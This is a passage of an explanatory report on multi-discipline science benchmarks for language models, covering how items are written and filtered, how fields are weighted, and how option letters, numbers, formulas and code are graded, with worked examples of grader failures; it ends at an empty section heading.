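# Multi-discipline science evaluation suites for language models, and what a single ranking hides

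## What a science suite contains and how a leaderboard uses it

A science evaluation suite tests what language models can do in several sciences. Most suites cover physics, chemistry and biology, and many add earth science, astronomy or materials science. Testers give every model the same questions, grade the answers and combine the grades into one percentage per model. A leaderboard ranks the models by that percentage. AI companies quote these results when they release a model, and scientists choosing a model for their work may well start with the leaderboard.

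Papers on this subject use terms loosely, so this report defines a few. An *item* is one question or task, together with a reference answer (the *answer key*) or some other means of checking a response. The *grader* is whatever determines whether a response is correct. It can be a simple matching rule, a program that runs tests on code, or a second language model, called a *judge model*. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule. A *suite* is a benchmark, or a collection of benchmarks, that covers several *fields*, meaning scientific disciplines such as chemistry or astronomy. An item's *task type* is what the model must do, such as recall a fact, derive a formula, write code, read a figure, or carry out an analysis. The *aggregate score* is the single number a leaderboard uses to rank models.

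### One item from question to rank

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is probably the best-known science benchmark of the past three years. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and leaderboards mostly use a subset of 198, GPQA Diamond. One physics question describes two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The model must choose which of four energy differences would let an experimenter tell the states apart. The energy of a state that lasts for a time τ is uncertain by roughly ħ/τ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For the shorter-lived state, this is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts. Only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger, so it is the correct answer, labeled C in one ordering of the options.

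Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests commercial models, gives the prompt and the grader for this item. The prompt tells the model to reason step by step and end with a sentence in a fixed form that names one letter. The grader is a search pattern that awards a point if the response contains "answer is (C)" or one of three close variants. Because it does not check the reasoning, a model can get the point after confusing the two lifetimes, and it might miss the point after deriving 10⁻⁴ correctly if it words its last line differently.

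Vals AI repeats this for all 198 items and takes the percentage correct, so each item is worth about half a percentage point. On 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview stood first with 95.45%, or 189 items. GPT-5.6 Sol stood second with 95.20%, or 188.5 items, half an item behind. The half presumably comes from averaging, since Vals AI describes two styles of prompt, one with worked examples and one without. The leaderboard has columns for price, token use and waiting time but not for physics, chemistry or biology, so a reader cannot tell whether the nine items the leader missed were spread over the three fields or mostly in one.

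A leaderboard rank belongs to a configuration, which includes the prompt, the tools and the budget as well as the model. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) makes this point for AI agents. Changing the configuration can have a large effect on scores. In *FrontierScience*, a suite from OpenAI, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) raised GPT-5.2's score on one set of items from 67.5% to 77.1% just by letting it reason for longer.

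Who runs the test could also matter, because AI companies publish GPQA scores for their own models. The research group Epoch AI compared those scores with its own runs and found no statistically significant difference for any of the top models it checked. Its own scores had a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so the comparison could have missed slight inflation in the companies' scores.

### Two kinds of suite

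Some suites, such as GPQA and FrontierScience, consist entirely of items that one team wrote for the purpose. The public part of FrontierScience has 160 items in physics, chemistry and biology: 100 short-answer problems in the style of the international science olympiads, and 60 research problems, 20 per field. The research problems have no single right answer, so each comes with a *rubric*, a list of separately scored criteria worth ten points in total. A judge model, GPT-5, scores each response against the rubric, and a response needs at least seven points to count as a success.

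*ATLAS* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is larger and broader. Its 798 items cover physics, materials science, chemistry, earth science, biology, mathematics and computer science. More than half have several parts, and a judge model compares the answer to each part with the answer key. Nearly a fifth of the items are in mathematics or computer science, so the total score does not measure natural science alone.

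Other suites collect existing benchmarks. *SciEvalKit* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines more than 15 of them across six fields and provides software to run them all in one pass. Each benchmark keeps its own format and grader. The software checks ChemBench's multiple-choice answers by matching letters, and it scores SciCode by the number of unit tests that the model's program passes. When matching rules cannot determine whether a written answer is right, the software can use a judge model.

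Collecting existing benchmarks is an easy way to cover fields that one team could not cover by itself, and it brings in specialists' work on climate, proteins or condensed matter. But it makes the effects of field and task type hard to separate. Among the text benchmarks in the first release of *SciEvalKit*, physics appears mainly as derivations, astronomy only as programming, and earth science only as knowledge questions. If a model does worse in astronomy than in earth science, it may be weaker at astronomy or at Python. A suite written as a whole can avoid this by using the same kinds of task in every field, although not all such suites do.

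The two overlap. Sun, Han and colleagues took most of the questions in *SciEval* from a community question-and-answer website, used GPT-4 to make them multiple-choice, and added material from three existing datasets.

### The suites since 2023

Science suites for language models have a short history, driven mostly by dissatisfaction with earlier tests. In *SciBench*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (July 2023) criticized existing benchmarks for staying at school level or, where they went further, needing only basic arithmetic. They collected 869 problems from ten college textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics and asked for a number as the answer, which makes guessing nearly useless. The best configuration they tried averaged 43.22% on the problems without figures.

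*SciEval* followed in August 2023 with about 18,000 questions in chemistry, physics and biology. It raised different objections: general benchmarks drew on teaching material, scientific ones covered a single discipline, and models might have seen the questions in training. To address the last problem, part of SciEval consists of questions that a program can generate afresh. Some of the fixed questions are easy. One sample item gives the amount of arsenic in moles and asks for the number of atoms, which takes one multiplication. GPT-4 averaged 74% on the fixed questions.

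David Rein and colleagues released GPQA in November 2023 for research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, rather than to rank models. They needed questions that experts could verify and clever non-experts could not look up. The results in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses GPQA as test material, suggest that they succeeded. Skilled non-experts scored 34% after spending more than half an hour per question with free use of the web. People who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions that the experts later recognised as flawed. GPT-4 scored 39%, not far above the *chance level* of 25%, which is the score that random guessing earns with four options.

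The next suites were larger. *SciKnowEval* (2024) had 28,000 questions, added materials science, and sorted its questions into five levels, from memory to application. *SuperGPQA* (2025) extended the GPQA idea to 285 graduate disciplines and over 26,000 questions.

Meanwhile, scores on GPQA itself rose from GPT-4's 39% to GPT-5.2's 92% in two years. The highest score now available is GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% from October 2026, or about seven wrong answers out of 198. It appears in the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, another company that runs its own tests. This score is not comparable with the experts' 65%, which the page places beside it, because the 65% comes from a wider set of questions than Diamond. Questions qualified for Diamond partly because expert validators answered them correctly, so experts should score higher there than on GPQA as a whole.

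A benchmark has reached *saturation* when top models score so high that it no longer separates them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) distinguishes ceiling saturation, when the best two or three models reach about 95%, from general saturation, when most models pass 90%. By these definitions, GPQA Diamond has reached ceiling saturation but not general saturation. Of the 138 models on the Vals AI list, 26 score above 90%, and the rest score as low as 27%. The benchmark therefore still separates weak models from strong ones, but the scores of the top 26 differ by only about ten items, spread across three sciences. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models.

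Saturation like GPQA's is common. *GIM* (2026) summarises a study by Akhtar and colleagues that found nearly half of 60 benchmarks saturated. Keeping test items private did not protect benchmarks from saturation, though those with expert-curated items took longer to saturate than those with crowdsourced ones.

Developers of the later suites give the saturation of earlier ones as their first reason for building new ones, and they also object to multiple-choice questions. *ATLAS* was designed so that leading models would pass fewer than 20% of its items, but GPT-5 scored 42.9% on its validation set at publication. In FrontierScience, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad items and 25% on the research items, which cover the same three fields.

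The newest tests tend to be narrower, or closer to laboratory practice. *PRL-Bench* (2026) covers only physics, and cites as one reason that FrontierScience has just 20 research questions in physics. The strongest models it tested score well below 50 out of 100. *FrontierMat* (2026) has 330 problems from materials research, and half of them were each solved by one model or none. Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which Artificial Analysis also runs, has 70 research workflows that a model completes at a computer terminal. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025), which reviewed more than 190 benchmarks, describes the same shift from static exams to tests of process and discovery.

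| Suite or benchmark | First release | Size | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench | July 2023 | 869 items | physics, chemistry, mathematics |
| *SciEval* | August 2023 | about 18,000 items | chemistry, physics, biology |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 448 items, 198 in Diamond | biology, physics, chemistry |
| *SciKnowEval* | June 2024 | 28,000 items | biology, chemistry, physics, materials science |
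| *SuperGPQA* | February 2025 | over 26,000 items | 285 graduate disciplines |
| *ATLAS* | November 2025 | 798 items | five natural sciences, mathematics, computer science |
| *SciEvalKit* | December 2025 | more than 15 benchmarks | life science, chemistry, earth science, materials science, physics, astronomy |
| FrontierScience | January 2026 | 160 public items | physics, chemistry, biology |
| *PRL-Bench* | April 2026 | not comparable | physics |
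| *FrontierMat* | October 2026 | 330 items | materials science |

Harder suites tend to be smaller. A suite with tens of thousands of easily produced questions has thousands for each field, while one with 160 questions that take more work to produce may have only 20 per field, which makes its field scores unreliable.

### One number for many sciences

An aggregate score is an average over whatever mix of items a suite contains. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* distinguishes success on that observed mix from the success a system would have on a stated target population of tasks. For a synthetic chemist, the target population is synthetic chemistry tasks. The overall ranking is useful to her if the models that lead it also lead in her field, but she usually can't check this because the leaderboard shows only the average.

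*SciEvalKit* shows that a model's overall rank can be a poor guide to its performance in a single discipline. Among 18 models from 2025 and earlier, Gemini 3 Pro led the overall text ranking with 50.58, and GPT-4o came fifteenth with 35.91. On one component, the 944 six-option protein questions of ProteinLMBench, GPT-4o scored 59 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 21, only a little above the chance level of 17, so a protein scientist who chose between them by overall rank would apparently have picked the wrong model.

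The protein scores seem odd. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.11 on the same questions, while blind guessing would have scored about 17, so ignorance of proteins is very unlikely to be the explanation. It seems more likely that the grader failed to find the model's answers, or that the responses ended before giving one. If so, the same fault may have lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score, and the reversal between the two models could be partly due to that fault.

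More recent evidence suggests that differences between fields can also be smaller than they first appear. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) tested models on 100 tasks in four disciplines and found a different leader in each. It then measured the lead of four top configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models over six Chinese models in each discipline. The largest lead exceeded the smallest by 0.154, but randomly shuffling the discipline labels produced a gap at least that large about 24% of the time. With 100 tasks, this is weak evidence that fields do not matter, but it is a good reason not to treat the four different leaders as a strong case for separate rankings.

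A single ranking can hide a weakness in one field, and a table of field scores can show differences that aren't real. Whether one number describes a model's ability in science or misleads someone who works in one field depends on how the total is produced from the items, starting with who writes them and how many each science gets.

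## How questions are collected and divided among the sciences

The developers of a suite decide where its questions come from, who checks them, which ones to discard and how many to keep in each field. FrontierScience is a useful example because its developers described these steps in some detail and acknowledged that one step puts OpenAI's own models at a disadvantage.

### Writing and reviewing the items

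Wang and colleagues at OpenAI recruited two groups of problem writers for FrontierScience. Forty-two former medalists and national team coaches from international science olympiads wrote the short-answer olympiad problems, and 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, wrote the research problems. An olympiad problem had to be at least as hard as one from an international contest and have a single number, formula or short phrase as its answer. A research problem had to be something a PhD researcher might run into during a project, take at least three to five hours to solve, and come with a ten-point rubric. Both groups could start from a known idea, but they had to change it enough that a model could not answer from memory.

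The medalists had all won in at least one of five contests: two in physics, two in chemistry and one in astronomy. The set also contains biology problems, though none of the five contests is in biology. If the list of contests is complete, the biology problems presumably came from coaches or from medalists in other sciences.

OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) lists four stages for each problem: creation, review, resolution and revision. At least one other expert in the field checked each olympiad problem. Research problems had at least two reviewers because they are graded with rubrics, which are newer and less exact than short answers. If the author and a reviewer could not agree, they dropped the problem. Experts in each field then reviewed the whole collection and chose 100 of more than 500 olympiad problems and 60 of more than 200 research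 problems to make public.

OpenAI keeps the rest private to watch for *contamination*, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. A much higher score on the public problems than on the private ones would suggest contamination. But the gap could also reflect a difference in difficulty, since the experts picked the public problems instead of drawing them at random.

*ATLAS* collects problems in a similar way, with more automation. Experts at PhD level or above, from more than 25 institutions, wrote the problems. Software compared each submission with existing benchmarks, papers and web pages, and a language model scored its originality. After the problem was tested against models, three anonymous reviewers from the same field judged its correctness, clarity and difficulty, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. In a final, semi-automated step, a language model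 broke the expert's answer into parts, checked the reasoning and rewrote it in a standard form. In one example, the expert had attributed a color change to hydrolysis, and this step changed the explanation to solvent extraction. The answer key is therefore partly the work of a model of the same general kind as those being tested.

### Discarding what models can already solve

Question writers for FrontierScience tested their drafts on OpenAI's internal models. If a model answered an olympiad draft correctly, the writer had to change the question. If a model scored highly on a research draft, the writer discarded or heavily reworked it. This filtering delays the benchmark's saturation.

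Removing the questions that a developer's own model solves also distorts comparisons between developers. Suppose two companies each have a model that solves 120 of 200 draft questions, and both models solve 90 of the same ones. The first company builds a benchmark from the 80 questions its own model failed. Its model has solved none of these, while the rival's model solves 30, or 37.5%, even though the two models did equally well on the drafts.

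Wang and colleagues expect a bias in this direction, and OpenAI describes the evaluation as "somewhat biased against these models relative to others". Neither estimates the size of the bias. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad set and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76%, but the difference may be larger without the bias.

Several things could explain the surprisingly high score of 77% on a set that OpenAI's models helped to filter. Wang and colleagues describe only "some selection" against models. GPT-5.2 may be stronger than the models that did the filtering, and it had a very large reasoning budget. Luck also plays a part, because a model that solves a problem half the time may fail it during filtering, which keeps it in the set, and then solve it on the next run. For the same reason, a model's score on a filtered set can rise a little without any improvement in the model.

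The other suites use different filters. *ATLAS* accepted a problem only if a group of leading reasoning models, with DeepSeek-R1 as the named example, solved it in 40% or fewer of ten attempts. The group therefore averaged at most 40% on the accepted problems at the time of selection, but models outside the group could score higher. Easier problems could also pass the filter by chance, since a model with a 50% chance of solving a problem will get four or fewer right out of ten about 38% of the time.

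*SuperGPQA* filtered its questions with seven models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. This spreads the disadvantage across more companies, although a developer with no model in the group still has a small edge. When several models chose the same wrong option, annotators flagged the question as suspicious and sent it to an expert. This check was sensible because filtering only by model failures would keep questions with wrong answer keys along with hard ones.

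Filtering also changes how a model's scores in different fields compare. Suppose a model solves 80% of the chemistry drafts and 40% of the biology drafts. If question writers in both fields keep revising until the model fails, the chemistry questions end up much harder than the biology ones, and the model's scores in the two fields move closer together. Wang and colleagues found that models perform about equally well in physics, chemistry and biology, and the filter may be part of the reason. On a filtered suite, similar field scores are weak evidence that models are equally good at the sciences themselves, and a low score in one field may reflect how persistently its question writers revised.

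### Starting from existing material

Writing hundreds of original problems is expensive, so several suites start from existing material. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) converts the theory exams of 13 recent olympiads. A curator collects the official questions, solutions and marking schemes. Software then reads the pages, including formulas and figures, and sorts the content into fields such as question, official answer and maximum score. Olympiad medalists check the result against the original, and each part of a problem is then exported as a separate record.

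*ScienceArena* uses each contest's problems unchanged, so no developer's models decided which ones were kept. However, the exam papers and solutions are public, and most of the models tested were released after the contests. Zhao and colleagues found only one narrow case in which a model clearly predated the test. Google released the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2025, before the chemistry and physics theory exams in July. The suite avoids the bias between developers that FrontierScience accepts in exchange for new questions, but it cannot rule out contamination.

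*SuperGPQA* covered so many disciplines by drawing on textbooks and exercise websites. At first its developers let undergraduates and master's students choose the sources, but experts judged many of the resulting questions too easy or unreliable, and a good part of the early budget was wasted. After that, only people who held or were pursuing a PhD chose sources, and they had to supply a screenshot of each original question. Students turned the material into multiple-choice questions with about ten options each. Experts then reviewed the suspicious ones, spending more than half an hour on each with free use of the web. The developers also came to distrust exercise websites, whose wrong solutions often matched the wrong answers of leading models.

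*Scientists' First Exam* (SFE; Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 830 questions about images, such as star spectra, weather radar charts and protein structures. For each of five fields, two to five experts turned broad research directions into specific tasks, 66 in all, and named the databases that could supply the raw data. The team rendered the data as images, and experts wrote a question and an answer for each case. Other experts cross-checked the content before a program checked the format. Questions have 2.3 images on average and as many as 18.

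*CURIE* (Cui, Shamsi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark developed mostly at Google, uses 429 research documents. Most of its ten tasks require the model to read a full paper and extract, derive or compute something from it. In one, the model must write code that reproduces the paper's calculations with density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method for predicting the properties of materials. One to three experts in each field chose the papers and wrote the reference answers, which average 954 words. The papers also needed permissive licenses, so copyright had some effect on what the benchmark covers.

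The developers of *SciEvalKit* had to choose among other people's benchmarks. They first consulted experts over several rounds about which tasks reflect real research. Then they applied five criteria:

- The tasks are grounded in real scientific content and reasoning.
- Domain experts have checked the questions, solutions and scoring.
- The benchmarks together cover the abilities the toolkit is meant to test, such as knowledge, code and hypothesis generation.
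- The benchmarks include several formats and kinds of data.
- A leading conference, a reputable research group or the wider community stands behind the benchmark.

None of *SciEvalKit*'s criteria sets how many benchmarks a field should get. The developers wanted all six fields in the toolkit, but one benchmark is enough to include a field. The fifth criterion probably favors fields where people have already published many benchmarks. Of the 23 benchmarks in the toolkit, eight are in life science, four in earth science, three each in physics and chemistry, and one each in materials science and astronomy. The other three span several fields.

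### Ease of grading decides much of the coverage

The olympiad set in FrontierScience has fewer biology problems than physics or chemistry problems because, according to Wang and colleagues, it is easier to write physics and chemistry problems whose answers reduce to a number or a formula. In their sample physics problem, for example, the model must find where a small mass can stay at rest relative to two larger masses that rotate around each other. The answer is a position on a line, −R(1 + 5α/12), where R is the distance between the larger masses and α is the second one's share of their combined mass. A response can be graded by checking whether it matches this expression.

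The biology sample question describes how two drugs change the length of the RNA that cells produce from a gene, and the model must name the process behind the change. The answer is "RNA polymerase elongation rate", the speed at which an enzyme copies the gene into RNA. The grader has to judge whether to accept a response with much the same meaning, such as "how fast transcription runs". The authors also had to find biology questions that a short phrase fully answers, and much of biology doesn't fit that form.

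Rubrics remove most of this obstacle, and the FrontierScience research set, which uses them, is split evenly among the three sciences. However, Wang and colleagues consider rubric grading less objective than checking a single number.

The same pressure seems to have shaped *Scientists' First Exam*. Its largest field is chemistry, where 13 of the 19 tasks have answers that the grader can compare directly with a reference and only one is open-ended. Its smallest is materials science, where six of the 11 tasks are open-ended. Public databases also hold measured properties for many molecules, so questions about molecules often have ready-made answers. With just five fields, the pattern is only suggestive.

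Even suites that allow long answers lean toward calculation. *ATLAS* has no simple multiple-choice format, but each answer must be objectively verifiable. Calculations and derivations make up 71.4% of its problems, and explanatory questions make up 10.2%. In *SuperGPQA*, calculation questions make up 66% of the items under science, 55% under engineering, and 3% under medicine. Its developers told annotators to prefer worked textbook examples and calculation problems because these made better multiple-choice questions than those already online. Science and engineering make up two-thirds of all items, although the developers gathered a similar number of reference books for every discipline. Some of that imbalance may come from how many disciplines fall under each heading.

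*ScienceArena* includes only one biology contest, compared with seven in physics and five in chemistry, even though the biology contest is the easiest of the 13 to grade because its answers come from an official key and need no judge model. The supply of public exam papers probably matters more than ease of grading. The biology paper is from 2023 and became public only in August 2025, according to the dates Zhao and colleagues give, whereas organizers usually release physics and chemistry papers within weeks.

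The format of the questions also affects how well a suite can cover each science. FrontierScience uses only text, which rules out problems that depend on reading a spectrum, a satellite image or a diffraction pattern. Much of the evidence in astronomy, earth science and materials science comes in such images and plots. SFE, the suite with the largest share of astronomy, is also the one built entirely around images.

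### How the items are divided

The table below gives each field's share in six suites, in percent. A dash means the suite has no separate heading for the field.

| Suite | What the shares count | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Earth science | Materials science | Astronomy | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience, research set | 60 items | 33 | 33 | 33 | – | – | – | – |
| *ATLAS* | 798 items | 22 | 15 | 13 | 14 | 18 | – | 19 |
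| *Scientists' First Exam* | 830 items | – | 35 | 18 | 20 | 7 | 19 | – |
| *CURIE* | 578 items | 20 | – | 35 | 3 | 41 | – | – |
| *ScienceArena* | 13 contests | 54 | 38 | 8 | – | – | – | – |
| *SciEvalKit* | 23 benchmarks | 13 | 13 | 35 | 17 | 4 | 4 | 13 |

SFE's developers published the number of tasks in each field but not the number of items, so its shares here are reconstructed from the published scores. Models earn points in tenths, so each percentage score in a field must equal a whole number of tenths divided by the number of items. The counts that fit are 158 for astronomy, 294 for chemistry, 151 for earth science, 153 for life science and 61 for materials science. Weighted by these counts, the field scores of OpenAI's o3 average 34.07, close to the published 34.08. The remaining 13 items are remote-sensing questions in earth science that have their own scoring.

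The *CURIE* row combines condensed matter physics with quantum computing, and proteins with biodiversity. Its total is the sum of the published task counts, which is two fewer than the 580 problems the developers report.

*SuperGPQA* is missing because its main question count combines the natural sciences under "Science", which has 37% of the total. Engineering has 30% and medicine 10%. Each of the benchmark's 285 disciplines has at least 50 questions.

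Astronomy has its own heading in two of the six suites. *SciEvalKit* covers astronomy and materials science with one benchmark each, and SFE has only 61 materials science items. Earth science's share ranges from 3% to 20% among the suites that include it. GPQA, which often appears on leaderboards, has no separate category for any of these three fields. A model could be poor at reading seismic data or classifying galaxies without scoring lower on most rankings labeled "science".

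Some astrophysics and materials chemistry questions are filed under physics or chemistry, so researchers in those fields cannot get a separate score for them. For example, the scientists who wrote FrontierScience's research problems included astrophysicists and materials chemists, and one of the five olympiads behind its short-answer set is in astronomy and astrophysics.

Each science's share also depends on the unit used to calculate it. *ScienceArena* gives each of its 13 contests equal weight in the final average, so biology counts for 8%. If the developers had added up points instead, biology would count for 29%, because its contest has 453 of the 1,541 points available.

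### What a field label can conceal

Most suites cover a narrower part of each discipline than a heading such as "chemistry" suggests, because a few experts or a few databases supplied the questions.

Materials science items make up 41% of *CURIE*, but 222 of the 239 concern density functional theory, and those 222 come from applying three tasks to the same 74 papers. A model that misunderstands one paper may lose credit on all three tasks. The "biodiversity" items are 138 maps from ecology papers, and the model must give the latitude and longitude of the area shown. This tests geography more than knowledge of species or ecosystems. Under "geospatial", the model must list the datasets used in 19 papers, some of them from economics and public health.

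In *Scientists' First Exam*, at least eight of the 19 chemistry tasks are about drugs, such as how the body absorbs a molecule or whether it binds to a protein, and none of the 19 covers electrochemistry or reaction rates. The earth science tasks are mostly about weather and climate, with a little oceanography and remote sensing and nothing on rocks or earthquakes. Five of the eight astronomy tasks involve estimating a quantity such as surface temperature or radial velocity from a star's spectrum, and the only task on galaxies is about their shapes. The life science category in *SciEvalKit* is unusually broad by comparison and includes locating organs in medical scans.

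The topics in FrontierScience's research set follow the specialties of the people who wrote it. Its twenty chemistry problems cannot cover the field, and the two that the developers published as examples are both about organic molecules with unusual electronic properties. This may be a coincidence, but with so few problems per field, a few authors from one specialty could change which parts of chemistry the suite tests.

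The mix of subfields in a science's question set matters because models' scores vary widely between subfields. Zhao and colleagues used a model to sort the *ScienceArena* questions into subfields. The models they tested averaged 78.4% in physical chemistry and 34.7% in stereochemistry, which deals with the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms. Some subfields contain few questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large. At these averages, a chemistry set with four-fifths physical chemistry and one-fifth stereochemistry would give a score of about 70%, and the reverse mix would give about 43%. A leaderboard would list either number as the chemistry score.

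## How answers are graded in each science

A grader must find the model's answer in a response that may run to thousands of words, then compare it with the answer key. In a science suite, the answer may be an option letter, a number, a formula, a program or several pages of argument, and each form can lead to different grading errors.

### Option letters

Rule-based graders for multiple-choice questions, such as the one Vals AI uses for GPQA, search the response for a set phrase that names an option, then compare that option's letter with the answer key. The comparison is trivial, so nearly all grading errors come from the search.

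*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how large these errors can be. The team collected responses from 19 models on 24 benchmarks, had people label the test responses as right or wrong, and counted how often various graders agreed with the labels. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's Simple Evals software agreed with 28% of the labels and OpenCompass, another widely used package, with 73%. GPT-4o, acting as a judge model, agreed with 97%. The test was hard for the rule-based packages because some prompts asked for no fixed answer format, and the team also reworded answer sentences and swapped some option letters for numerals. On a leaderboard that uses one strict prompt, rule-based grading should be much more accurate than 28%.

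The search also fails more often for some models. In *ABCD* (2026), which used a ten-option benchmark, the main search rules found an answer in about 98% of responses for most models, but in only 70–80% for two DeepSeek models.

Developers differ on how to score a response that the grader cannot read. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) marks it wrong, partly because following the required format is itself an ability. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) leaves it out of the score, and *ABCD* substitutes a random option. Suppose a model answers 100 ten-option questions, the grader can read 75 of the responses, and 60 of those are correct. The model scores 60% under the first method, 80% under the second and about 62.5% under the third. The choice hardly matters when the grader can read nearly everything, as in the chatbot study, where it read 99.9% of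 responses.

### Numbers and formulas

*MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, has a typical numeric grader. The grader takes the model's last boxed expression. If there is none, it looks for a line labeled as the answer, then the last equation, then the last number. It converts the result to the answer key's unit and accepts it if it falls within a set tolerance. It rejects ranges and lists of alternatives, so a model cannot gain by hedging.

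The gray and the sievert both reduce to joules per kilogram, but the sievert also accounts for how much biological harm a type of radiation does. *MedPhysBench* treats them as different quantities, whereas a unit converter that checked only dimensions would accept one in place of the other.

How much numerical error to accept is also a scientific decision. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audited four such checkers and found that one accepted any answer within 0.01% of the key, so it accepted 10,001 when the key was 10,000. That is harmless for a wavelength in nanometers but wrong for a count of base pairs in a gene. FrontierScience leaves the decision to its judge model, which is instructed to allow for rounding to one decimal place. This works for 6.69 and 6.7, but it is unclear how the judge should treat 0.04 and 0.01, which both round to 0.0.

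A formula is harder to check because it can be written in many ways. The answer to the FrontierScience problem about a mass near two rotating bodies is −R(1 + 5α/12), and a model might write −R − 5αR/12 instead. A computer algebra program can check that the difference between the two simplifies to zero, but only if it can parse both formulas and the model has used the same symbols as the key. One sample problem in *SciEvalKit* asks for the probability that a particle stays in its lowest energy state after a sudden change in the forces on it. The key gives both 2^(5/4)/(1 + √2) and its value, 0.9852. If the key gave only the exact form, a grader that compared formulas without evaluating them would reject the decimal.

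Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic graders, mostly graders used to train models. On mathematics, rule-based checkers accepted 86–93% of the correct answers and almost no wrong ones. On general science questions, they accepted only 35–58% of the correct answers. A model that solves 60% of the items in each area would score 54% in mathematics if the checker accepted nine in ten of its correct answers, and 30% in science if the checker accepted half of them.

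Small choices in the grading software can matter as much as the subject. Gupta and Joshi report that the four checkers in the audit accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct rewrites. One failed mostly on spaces and punctuation, and could reject an expression it had already accepted if a full stop was added after it. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also finds that when correct physics answers were marked wrong, rule-based graders were responsible in most cases.

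### Programs and unit tests

When the answer is a program, the grader runs it on prepared inputs and compares the outputs with known results. One task in SciCode, a benchmark of research programming, is to write a function that solves a system of linear equations by the conjugate gradient method, which improves an initial guess step by step. The test software joins the model's code to the rest of the problem, loads the required libraries and runs the tests.

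Such tests check only what a program returns, not how it works. A function that called a ready-made solver instead of using the method the task asked for would return nearly the same numbers and would presumably pass. A correct function could fail because it returned the number of steps along with the solution.

On general programming benchmarks, unit tests are wrong mostly because there are too few of them to catch incorrect programs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, in which the original tests accepted about 15% of programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger set had also rejected correct programs.

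Scoring can also be all or nothing. Every SciCode score in *SciEvalKit* is a multiple of 1/65, apart from rounding, which suggests that the benchmark scores 65 whole problems and gives no credit for a problem with any faulty part. Gemini 3 Pro's 16.92% would then mean 11 solved problems, and GPT-4o's 4.62% would mean three.

### Scores below chance level

ProteinLMBench, the protein benchmark in *SciEvalKit*, has six options per question, so guessing should score 16.7%, give or take one or two points. Four of the 18 models scored well below that, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.11, while GPT-5.1 scored 68.22.

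| Model | Listed score | Correct answers | Largest plausible share of usable responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.11 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.34 | 41 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.04 | 57 | 36% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 11.65 | 110 | 70% |

The last column assumes that responses with a readable option letter are correct at least as often as guesses. Under that assumption, Gemini 2.5 Pro's single point corresponds to about six responses with a readable letter out of 944.

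The probability of getting at most one of the 944 questions right by guessing is below 1 in 10⁷⁰. Tempting wrong options could push a model somewhat below chance, which might be enough to explain Claude 4.1 Opus's score. But to get almost every question wrong, a model would have to know the right answers and avoid them. More likely, the grader found no valid letter in most responses because the format was unreadable, the response ended too early, or the model refused to answer.

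This explanation is inferred from the scores, because the paper that presents them does not give a cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.29 on the climate benchmark and 83.23 on the materials benchmark, whose sample questions are also multiple-choice, so the grader can generally read its answers. It also scored 52.33 on a biomedical benchmark, so the problem seems specific to the protein questions. When the search rules fail, the toolkit has a second step that infers the intended option from free text. If that step ran, odd wording alone should not account for 943 lost answers, and refusals or empty responses become more likely. Safety filters that react to protein sequences are one possible cause.

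A grader has failed on this scale before. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, the first version of the software could not find an answer in 97.99% of the Korean responses from Gemma-3-4B-It, a small Google model, compared with 13.33% of its English ones. After the developers improved answer extraction for Korean, the failure rate was below 15% for every model.

Two other scores in *SciEvalKit* are exactly 0.00. Neither can be called below chance, because guessing a formula or a program earns nothing. GLM-4.5V scored 0.00 on CMPhysBench, a condensed matter benchmark where every other model scored at least 26.9. On PHYSICS, the toolkit's other physics benchmark, it scored 26.85, close to GPT-4o's 28.80. A model that can do that much physics should have solved something on CMPhysBench, so a technical fault is the more likely explanation.

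DeepSeek-R1's zero on SciCode is weaker evidence, because a model that typically solves three of the 65 problems would solve none about 5% of the time. But DeepSeek-R1 also scored 0.11 on AstroVisBench, the astronomy programming benchmark, where every other model except GLM-4.5V scored about 30 or more. Near-zero scores on both programming benchmarks suggest that the software could not extract or run its code. DeepSeek-R1 came third on CMPhysBench, which needs no code.

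A published count of unreadable responses would usually let readers tell formatting failures from wrong answers. *Intention Collapse* (2026) reports each model's accuracy alongside the share of its responses that contain a single valid option.

### Rubrics and the pass mark

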